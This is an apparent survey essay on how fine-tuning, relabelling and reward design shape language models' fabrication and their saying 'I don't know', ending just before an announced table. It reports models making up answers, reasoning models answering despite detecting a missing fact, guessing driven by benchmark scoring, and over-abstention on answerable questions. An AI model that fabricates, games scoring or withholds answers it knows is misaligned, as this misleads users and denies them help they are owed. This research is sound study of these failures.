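The model learned the Known answers much faster than the Unknown ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the Known answers but only a few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown examples did almost no harm, since removing them barely changed the accuracy. With further training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. So Goldberg's readers were right that a model can memorize such answers, but it needs many passes through the data and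 gets worse at other questions in the process.

A simple formula describes the decline:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

*N* is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers count the Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. In a set with equal numbers of each, learning all the Known answers adds about 3.7 points and learning all the Unknown ones subtracts about 4.2. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across the runs. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy after their peak, so long training alone doesn't explain the decline.

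Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on questions of a single grade. The table gives accuracy at the peak and after 50 epochs.

| Training questions | All test questions | HighlyKnown test questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5%, then 40.0% | 98.7%, then 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6%, then 43.2% | 98.4%, then 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2%, then 35.4% | 95.0%, then 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5%, then 25.8% | 95.6%, then 55.8% |

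After learning thousands of answers that the base model didn't know, the fine-tuned model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, which are the ones the base model had answered most reliably. The best training questions were those that the base model answered correctly only some of the time. A developer who keeps only the HighlyKnown questions therefore loses about three points of accuracy.

Stopping training at the peak avoids most of the damage, although a dataset that mixes many tasks may have no single best stopping point. Early stopping may do less to prevent fabrication, because a model learns the form of an answer early. These tests also wouldn't reveal a habit of guessing, since they count both a wrong guess and "I don't know" as incorrect.

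### Forgetting or making things up?

Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the base model could answer. These aren't quite the errors that the argument predicts, because a model that follows the answer-always rule would still get those questions right and would fabricate only where it lacks the knowledge. To lose accuracy on them, the model must have learned something worse, such as answering without drawing on what it knows.

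They believe this is what happened, because the damage spread to seven kinds of fact absent from training. For example, learning the locations of certain places made the model worse at questions about who founded a company. The effect was smaller for these seven kinds of fact than for the kinds in training, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, in which new facts interfere with old ones about similar things. They reproduced the decline in newer open models. A small Qwen model trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts at first answered 93% of held-out HighlyKnown questions correctly, but its accuracy fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts.

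They then taught the model which countries a large number of invented places belong to. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million places, the realistic names cost it 39 points of accuracy on real places, and the identifiers never cost it more than 4. With 10,000 places, they also tried names in which random characters replaced one or two parts:

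| Names of the 10,000 invented places | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|
| Pieced together from real names | 10.3 points |
| One part random | 7.2 points |
| Two parts random | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 2.1 points |

Kaplan and colleagues model the network's memory as a store that links the internal representation of each subject to an answer. In this model, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to how similar the two names' representations are. An identifier resembles no real city, so learning its country leaves the other answers almost unchanged. If confident answers to unknown questions had instead taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, all four sets should have done similar damage.

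The comparison of names isn't decisive by itself, because a model could have learned to invent countries only for things that look like identifiers. The harmful behaviour in the emergent misalignment experiments likewise weakened on prompts further from the training data. Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a learned habit. They trained only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and left the rest of the network unchanged. This model saw the same confident answers to the same unknown questions but learned only 1% of them. It still answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. Seeing such answers did little harm to existing knowledge unless the model also memorized them.

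Interference therefore seems the better explanation of why a tuned model gets Milan wrong. But the experiments on forgetting tested only questions that the base model could already answer, so they don't show how a model will reply about a place that was missing from its training data, which is the case that matters for fabrication.

### The best blind guess

Kang and colleagues studied unfamiliar questions directly. They suggest that a model which can't learn the separate answers to its unfamiliar training examples learns one response pattern that suits all of them as well as possible:

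$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here *P* is a probability distribution over responses that doesn't depend on the question. The training signal *s*ᵢ for example *i* is a target response in SFT and a reward function in RL, and *L* is the loss. The distribution with the lowest total loss is the best "blind guess". In SFT, it gives each response a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If six of ten unfamiliar examples have the target "I don't know", the best blind guess gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.6. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will fall back on the same distribution when a user asks an unfamiliar question.

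They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct option a probability below about 70%. In one training set the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four options, and in the other they were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both tuned models favoured the correct option. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each option, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C. A model that doesn't know the answer has no obvious reason to favour B and C, so the preference must have come from the training examples.

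With TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they compared three ways of labelling the same examples:

| Targets for familiar questions | Targets for unfamiliar questions | Tuned model's responses as questions get less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | More and more wrong answers |
| Correct answers | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| Mostly correct answers, some "I don't know" at random | The same random mixture | "I don't know" at about the same rate throughout |

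The first model learned to make up answers even though its dataset contained no false ones. The third model is a control for the second, since both datasets contain the same number of "I don't know" targets. When these targets were assigned to random questions, the model learned to output "I don't know" but not when to do so. The targets therefore have to be assigned to the questions that the base model can't answer.

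The developer's screened set contains no unfamiliar examples, so the sum in the formula is empty. Every distribution minimizes an empty sum equally well, so the hypothesis can't be used to predict how her model will answer the question about Benedict. Its answer depends on how the base model tends to respond and on how far the training to answer generalizes.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral 7B, another open model of that generation. They acknowledge that their account fits completely unfamiliar questions better than the many questions a model half knows.

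### When a guess is worth it

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid the problem, because it gives the model a low score for a wrong answer rather than showing it a correct answer to imitate. Goldberg considers reinforcement learning necessary for this reason. Whether it teaches the model to abstain depends on how the training scores each response.

Let a correct answer score *r*, a wrong answer −*w* and an abstention *a*. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right does better to answer when

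$$rp - w(1-p) > a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{a+w}{r+w}.$$

Both schemes of Kang and colleagues described earlier give +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The threshold is therefore 0.6 when abstaining scores 0, and 0 when abstaining scores −3. A random choice among four options has an expected score of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, so guessing is better than abstaining when abstaining scores −3 but worse when it scores 0.

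On unfamiliar questions, the models trained with a reward of −3 for abstaining increasingly guessed, while those trained with a reward of 0 increasingly abstained. Before this RL training, Kang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models to abstain on 50% of the multiple-choice questions and 40% of the trivia questions. RL can only reward responses that the model produces, so it can't reward abstention in a model that never says "I don't know". Goldberg had pointed out this difficulty and suggested starting with some supervised examples of abstention.

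In RL, the scores for long answers often come from a reward model, a second language model trained to score responses, which also has gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained some reward models on data in which every unfamiliar response was correct, and these gave high scores to unfamiliar claims whether or not they were true. Reward models trained on data in which every unfamiliar response was false gave such claims low scores. So a developer who moves from supervised examples to RL can still reward fabrication if the reward model has learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores.

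This suggests training the reward model to be cautious. Kang and colleagues trained one on responses from the same base model it was built on. Those responses were usually wrong on unfamiliar topics, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. For comparison, they trained another on responses from GPT-3.5, which had different knowledge. They then used each reward model to train a model to write biographies and plot summaries. The two models stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the cautious reward model stated far fewer false ones.

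### Training only on what the model can recall

If unknown facts in the training answers cause fabrication, removing those facts should reduce it. Becker and colleagues tried this on ordinary instruction data, whose responses contain many claims. Their method, Recall Rewrite, checks each claim with the recall test described earlier. Another model then rewrites the response without the claims that the base model couldn't recall, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, about 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed the test.

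They asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims was 36.0% for the model trained on the original responses and 56.2% for the one trained with Recall Rewrite. On a second test about 500 varied entities, the share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. A model trained on the much larger Tülu 3 dataset scored 34.4% on biographies, slightly worse than the model trained on the original responses, so more data of the usual kind didn't help.

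Recall Rewrite also removes claims, shortens responses and adds refusals, and any of these might make a model more careful. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which every training set had the same prompts, 1,777 responses and 302 refusals. They varied only whether the factual claims in the responses were known or unknown to the base model. The last three rows of the table show the results.

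| Training data | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Controlled, all claims known | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Controlled, half known | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| Controlled, none known | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three controlled models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose other training responses stayed within the base model's knowledge learned to refuse often. The refusals had little effect when the other responses went beyond that knowledge. The randomly placed "I don't know" targets in the trivia experiment failed in a similar way.

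The model trained on responses in which half the claims were known was hardly better than the one trained on responses in which none were. This differs from the steady decline that Gekhman and colleagues measured, and suggests that a developer who removes only some of the unknown claims may gain little. The experiment used one model and one dataset, and the training responses differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims when all were known and 12.6 when none were.

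Based on the figures in the table, Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. Becker and colleagues report that another measure, FActScore, rose from 34.1 to 76.4 on the biographies. FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, so the 252 refusals alone contribute about 50 of the 76 points. Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the original model had made up claims, which is what the developer would want, but this also means that part of the higher share of supported claims comes from avoiding the hardest subjects.

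Some refusals were plainly wrong. The model declined 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, most of them requests for creative writing. In a test with invented concepts, it declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, up from 44%, but also about 27% of the answerable ones, up from about 12%.

Liu and colleagues keep the unknown facts but teach them to the model first. They train one set of added weights on many paraphrases of every fact that the fine-tuning examples require. Then they freeze these weights and train a second set on the task. By that stage, the model knows when John Estes was born, so training on the example no longer rewards it for inventing a year. Finally, they remove the first set and keep the second. Liu and colleagues report that teaching the facts in advance made the final model more accurate on both short questions and long answers, and that their method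 outperformed earlier ones. The gain in accuracy suggests that fine-tuning on unknown facts does harm.

A variant of the method uses invented people to give the model examples that distinguish the rules. One set of weights contains only the birth year of one such person, Avery Linwood, and another contains only her birthplace. The model gets the same request for her biography with each set, but the target mentions only the fact in that set. A typical biography would be wrong in both cases, so the model has to learn to use the information in its current weights.

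### Guessing before fine-tuning

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining already produces confident falsehoods, and that fine-tuning and later training fail to remove them because of how developers score their models. One of Goldberg's readers, by contrast, assumed that pretraining doesn't teach a model to lie.

The first half of their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a calibrated base model must state falsehoods about such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. A model is calibrated if the statements it considers likely make up the same share of its own output as of real text. Minimizing the pretraining loss tends to produce calibrated models.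 Because real text is full of birthdays, a calibrated model also has to state birthdays often, including those of people whose birthdays it never learned. Facts that appear once matter because their number is a good estimate of how many facts the data miss altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". In their simplified setting, with at least 99% probability,

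$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *m* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. For birthdays *m* is 364. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is 0, the model must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time, even if every birthday in its training data is correct.

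This closely resembles Schulman's and Goldberg's argument, except that it concerns the people who wrote the pretraining text rather than those who write fine-tuning answers. In both cases, the text states facts that appear too rarely for the model to learn them, and the model learns to make statements of the same kind.

Kalai and colleagues think fabrication can be avoided after pretraining. A system that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never fabricates, although it isn't calibrated in their sense. They attribute the persistence of fabrication to how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. In the formula for rewards, *r* is 1 and both *w* and *a* are 0, so the threshold is 0 and a model should always guess. They propose stating a confidence target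 *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above that confidence. The trivia experiment's scores of +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining correspond to a target of 0.6.

They argue from incentives and don't test whether new scoring rules would change how companies train their models. Kang and colleagues provide the best experimental support, with models that guessed or abstained depending on the score for abstaining.

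### What correcting the labels should do

The explanations differ mainly on where the guessing starts. If it starts in pretraining, fine-tuning can reduce it overall even when some of the fine-tuning answers encourage it. This helps answer another reader's objection under Goldberg's note. In OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, the model with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than the base model. Schulman's argument implies only that the same fine-tuning with known facts would have reduced hallucination further, which is the comparison that Becker and colleagues made.

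Neither benchmark scores nor unknown facts in the fine-tuning data explain all the fabrication. Benchmark scores can't explain why Becker and colleagues' controlled models differed, because they all had the same base model and no reward for accuracy. Even when every factual claim in the training responses was known, 48% of the claims in the model's biographies were unsupported, as one would expect if the base model already tended to guess. If a model can no longer recall a fact that is common in the pretraining text, interference is the most likely cause, since Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors about facts that appear many times.

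The explanations also predict different results when a developer replaces the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". If Schulman is right, the model will abstain more on questions it can't answer. If interference is the cause, the model will keep its existing knowledge because it no longer memorizes new facts. Kalai and colleagues would expect an improvement, but not a lasting one if the developer later chooses or trains models by accuracy alone.

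Gekhman and colleagues made this change to a training set that was half Unknown. At its peak, the model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 43.0% right. The relabelled model answered 58.7% of the questions at its peak and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs, it was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, while the original model had fallen to 38.8%. Over all the test questions, the relabelled model's peak results were about 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the original. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would therefore rank the original model higher, but one that also subtracts a point for each wrong answer would give the original model −14 points per 100 questions and the relabelled model about +14.

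## Training a model to say "I don't know", and the rules it may learn instead

Gekhman and colleagues' relabelled model got about 7 fewer questions in every 100 right than the original, so it was evidently answering "I don't know" to some questions it could have got right. Researchers call this over-abstention. Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data excludes the rule "always answer", but several other rules can still fit the data.

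Suppose our developer keeps her 300 known questions and adds 100 unknown ones, each with the response "I don't know". All 100 are about small American places, like the question about Benedict, and all have the form "Where is X located?" None of the known questions has either feature. The table lists four rules she might teach by accident, each with a question that distinguishes it from the answer-if-known rule. We assume the base model knows Punxsutawney from *Groundhog Day*.

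| The model says "I don't know" when | Separating question | Response under this rule | Response under answer-if-known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is rare | What did Napoleon eat on his tenth birthday? | A fabrication | I don't know |
| The question is about a small American place | Which state is Punxsutawney in? | I don't know | Pennsylvania |
| The wording resembles that of the unknown training questions | Where is Paris located? | I don't know | France |
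| A random draw comes up, about a quarter of the time | Who wrote *Hamlet*? (asked 100 times) | About 25 times "I don't know" | Shakespeare every time |

The rule about rare names may be the hardest to notice. Models usually know less about obscure people and places, so the rule gives the right kind of response to most questions. The fixed-rate rule fits the examples much less well. On the choice between answering and abstaining, its average loss is −(0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75), or about 0.56, while a rule that correctly predicts every choice has a loss near 0. A model should learn a fixed rate only if it finds no difference between the questions paired with answers and those paired with "I don't know", as in the experiment that placed "I don't know" targets at random.

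### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

The standard way to build such a dataset is R-Tuning, a method from 2024. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, describe its steps:

1. Ask the base model every question in a training set.
2. Sort the questions into known and unknown by whether its answer was correct.
3. Keep the correct answers to the known questions and replace the others with "I don't know".
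4. Fine-tune the model on both groups.

A stricter version samples ten answers per question and keeps only the questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. Other versions sort questions by how much the sampled answers disagree, which works without an answer key.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, tested how well R-Tuning carries over to new questions. They trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about relations between things, then tested it on ParaRel, trivia, real Google queries (Natural Questions) and science exam questions (SciQ).

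| Test questions | Correct before | Correct after | Abstained on unknown questions | Abstained on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8% | 40.5% | about 75% | about 14% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | about 73% | about 51% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | about 75% | about 56% |
| SciQ | 65.3% | 14.6% | about 81% | about 71% |

We calculated the last two columns from the combined scores that An and Xu report, assuming that the tuned model failed every question the base model had failed. The figures are therefore approximate, but the pattern is clear. The tuned model separated known from unknown questions fairly well on the kind of question it was trained on. On science questions, it answered "I don't know" about three times in four, and nearly as often for known questions as for unknown ones.

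Over-abstention has three possible explanations. The labels may be wrong, so the model learns to abstain on questions it could answer. The model's estimates of its own confidence may be accurate, but its threshold for answering may be too high. Or the model may have learned a different rule that happened to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't in the training set.

### Questions the model half knows

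An and colleagues blame the labels. A model can get a question right by luck, or get it wrong because of the format of its answer. When they plotted the model's internal activity for known and unknown questions, the two groups overlapped in a wide "gray zone". R-Tuning gives questions in this zone opposite labels even though the model represents them similarly.

Such labels can cause over-abstention even if they err equally often in both directions. Suppose the base model has a 60% chance of being right on each of many similar questions. R-Tuning then labels about 60% of them with the correct answer and 40% with "I don't know". A model that fits these labels as well as possible gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 on a new question of this kind. It divides the remaining 0.6 among the possible answers, and if the right one gets 60% of that, its probability is only 0.36. If the model always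 gives its most probable response, it will abstain, even though its answer would probably have been right. In general, if the base model has a chance *p* of being right, this idealized model abstains when 1 − *p* > *p*², which is when *p* is below about 0.62.

An and colleagues' remedy, GeoDe, drops the doubtful questions. They sort 10,000 trivia questions by whether the model answers correctly, and use them to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. They apply the probe to the rest of the training questions, keep the 25% furthest from the probe's dividing line, and label each by the probe's prediction.

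The table gives two scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B. The first combines the share of the tuned model's answers that are right with the share of known questions it still answers correctly. The second does the same for abstention on unknown questions.

| Training labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 77.3 / 71.6 | 47.0 / 78.1 | 69.9 / 58.2 |
| Probe's labels, no filtering | 78.8 / 72.8 | 51.6 / 79.1 | 81.4 / 53.4 |
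| Probe's labels, clearest 25% (GeoDe) | 80.9 / 73.7 | 54.0 / 78.4 | 81.9 / 58.5 |

Better labels helped by only a few points on trivia, the source of the training questions. The large gain in answering on SciQ appeared before any filtering, so it came from using the probe's labels rather than from discarding borderline questions. On Qwen3-8B, GeoDe improved both scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but lowered the answering score on SciQ from 86.5 to 81.8.

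### Preferences and rewards

A relabelled example shows the model only what to say. Preference training also shows it what not to say, by pairing a preferred response *y*⁺ with a rejected one *y*⁻. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common form, the loss for a pair is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability before this stage, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. For an unknown question, the developer can mark "I don't know" as preferred to a fabrication, and for a known question she can mark the correct answer as preferred to "I don't know". If she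 includes only pairs for unknown questions, a model that always abstains fits them perfectly.

Reinforcement learning lets her set the required confidence directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable score *a* for "I don't know". By the reward formula in the previous section, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. They trained two small models on about 8,000 questions from medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know", and tested them on about 100 others.

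| Score for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

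Qwen behaved roughly as the formula predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a score of −0.5 Qwen had no reason to abstain, and it never did. With a score of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the untrained model. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Granite's behaviour is harder to explain by its threshold. When abstaining scored 0, it answered 21 questions in 100 and got 15 of them (71%) right. That is above the 65% needed when abstaining scores 0.3, so it should have kept answering such questions, but it abstained on all of them. Continuing to answer them would have raised its average score per question only from 0.3 to 0.324, a difference that training can easily miss. The 71% is also uncertain because there were so few test questions.

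On open-ended mathematics problems, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training, it had said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of them, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore added supervised examples first. In one version, they relabelled a random 30% of the questions as "I don't know". In the other, called R-Tuning, they relabelled the questions that the model had got wrong. They expected R-Tuning to do better, but with a score of −0.5 for abstaining, the model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong after random relabelling, compared with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong after R-Tuning. It abstained on 39% and 44.4% respectively.

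Their explanation is that R-Tuning had turned about 60% of the targets into "I don't know", and the model never recovered. If so, the proportion of abstentions in the training data matters as much as which questions they are attached to. But the model trained on random labels also learned little about when to abstain. When it answered a medical question, it was right 49% of the time, close to the original model's 47% when it had to answer everything, so it abstained at almost the same rate on questions it knew and questions it didn't. The medical results don't clearly favour random labels, since the R-Tuning model answered more of the questions correctly (47% against 39%) but also more of them incorrectly (45% against 40%).

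### Why models abstain too often

An and Xu base the reward on how consistent the model's answers are. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", with "unsure" counted as abstaining. Another model groups the answers by meaning. An answer marked "sure" earns a point if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, and one marked "unsure" earns a point if its group contains fewer than five. If the model is asked for the capital of Toledo District and says "Punta Gorda" six times and "Belmopan" four times, it earns points for marking the first answer "sure" and the second "unsure", whereas R-Tuning would give the whole question one label. A model could collect these points by repeating the same false answer, so An and Xu add a separate reward for being correct.

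FiSCoRe also used ParaRel for training, but its effects carried over much better to other datasets. By the same approximate calculation as before, the tuned model abstained on about 50% of unknown trivia questions and only 5% of known ones. The figures were 68% and 34% on Natural Questions, and 46% and 14% on SciQ. However, it abstained on fewer unknown questions than the R-Tuning model did, and its abstention score on ParaRel itself was lower, at 67.1 against 79.6.

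An and Xu attribute the weakness of earlier methods to coarse labels, but one of their own comparisons suggests that labels are only a small part of the problem. They sorted the training data by how much the sampled answers disagreed, then used the same data to train one model by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning. The supervised model got 24.0% of the trivia questions and 9.2% of the science questions right, while the reinforcement learning model got 47.3% and 46.4%.

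A high threshold doesn't explain the R-Tuning results well either. A higher confidence threshold on trivia than on ParaRel would have raised abstention on both known and unknown questions. But the model abstained on about three in four unknown questions in both datasets, while its abstention on known questions rose from 14% on ParaRel to 51% on trivia. The FiSCoRe model, also built from Llama 3, could distinguish known from unknown trivia questions, which is evidence against the explanation that the base model lacks this ability on trivia.

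That leaves the wrong rule as the most likely explanation for the failure on new kinds of question. A model that had learned to answer only when a question resembled the known ParaRel examples would behave much like this one. When An and colleagues applied R-Tuning to the same base model using varied trivia questions, it scored 69.9 for answering on SciQ, compared with 32.1 after training on ParaRel. The two papers scored answers differently, so the exact gap means little, but it's too large to ignore. These results don't identify the cue the model used, which could be wording, topic or something less obvious. The model also withheld answers to 14% of the known questions on ParaRel itself, but borderline labels could easily explain that.

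### Other reasons to abstain

A question can also be unanswerable for reasons that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. One example in Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, is a user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

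- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions with a false premise
- questions about events after the model's training data ends
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- problems that lack a necessary fact, like the dog's weight
- requests whose intended meaning is unclear

Any response that avoids a definite answer counts as abstaining, including a request for the missing information. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Another language model labels each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time.

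The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, abstained on nearly all the questions in a set of well-known unknowns, but on almost none in a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models did little better than small ones. So a model can abstain reliably for one reason and rarely for another, much as we would expect if training had taught it several narrower rules.

Kirichenko and colleagues also measured Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. On most kinds of question, abstention tended to rise during supervised fine-tuning and again during preference training. This is only indirect evidence that preference training can teach abstention, since the preference data served many other purposes. But on problems with a missing fact, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such problems. The last stage, reinforcement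 learning with a checker for correct answers, reduced abstention.

Training for step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in ordinary problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers, so in some cases the model had detected the problem but answered anyway. Allowing longer reasoning made one of them more accurate on answerable questions, but no better and sometimes worse at abstaining. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

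### Losing the habit in later fine-tuning

A model that has learned to admit ignorance can lose the habit when someone teaches it new facts. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, a paper that NeurIPS 2025 lists as *Don’t Make It Up*, started from two chat models that already abstained on unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned each on three sets of new facts, two invented and one from news reports of early 2025. Then they asked questions about other things the models could not know. One was whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025. The original Llama 3 replied that it had no information about this. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." (The correct answer is Pope Francis.)

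The table shows how often human judges found that a model had properly admitted ignorance, as a range across the three sets of facts. Every model reproduced the new facts almost perfectly.

| Fine-tuning method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Mixing in other data | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

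Each new fact was in effect a confident answer to a question the model couldn't have answered before, the kind of example Schulman warned about. Updating fewer weights with LoRA gave little protection, and R-Tuning gave hardly any.

SEAT, Shen and colleagues' own method, changes fine-tuning in two ways, and they found that it needs both to work well. It freezes most of the weights, chosen at random. It also copies each training question, replacing the real subject with an invented name, and uses the KL divergence described earlier to penalize any change in the model's response to the copy. For example, a question about where a real person lives becomes one about where a nonexistent person lives, and the original model would have answered that it didn't know. The copies are discriminating examples because they separate "this person lives in Lisbon" from "every question of this form has an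 answer". The developer doesn't need any of the data that first taught the model to abstain.

### Current models

Companies can now see their models' abstention in public rankings. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting with a net score of 67 and 79% of its answers correct. This implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and gives no answer or a partial one to the remaining 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

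Google's Gemini 4 models are far more cautious. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists fewer hallucinations as one of the two main sources of that model's gains. But neither model is in the top three by net score. Third place is 64, so neither can have answered much more than two-thirds of the questions correctly. A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%.

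Recent versions of Claude illustrate a change of threshold. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out in the net score, so about half of the extra answers must have been wrong. Anthropic reports the same pattern for Mythos 5.1, which abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. A model would behave like this if it began to answer questions it had an even chance of getting right.

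Neither the net score nor the hallucination rate shows whether a model could have answered the questions it declined. Gemini 4 may be able to answer fewer questions than Claude Fable 5.2, or it may be declining questions it could have answered. A tester could find out by making it guess on every question it declined and counting the correct guesses.

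## Testing behaviour with questions on which the rules disagree

Making a model guess on the questions it declined would show how many right answers it withheld, but not why. A model that answers only when its confidence is high and a model that declines questions with unusual names could withhold the same number of right answers. If two rules agree on every kind of question in the training set, a held-out test can't distinguish them, so a tester needs questions on which the rules disagree.

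### Crossing knowledge with appearance

Suppose our developer has trained her model on her 300 known and 100 unknown questions and wants to find out whether it abstains because it lacks the answer or because the question looks obscure. Usually both are true of the same questions, so she has to pick questions for which only one is true. She always asks "In what year was this person born?", so that only the name changes, and she asks it about four groups of people.

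The table lists one person from each group and how often each rule predicts "I don't know". The percentages are illustrative. We assume that a model departs from its rule on 5% of questions, that the surface cue is an unusual-looking name, and that the fixed-rate rule is to answer "I don't know" to a random quarter of questions. We also assume that the base model has learned when the poet Wisława Szymborska was born and that its training data contained nothing about John Estes.

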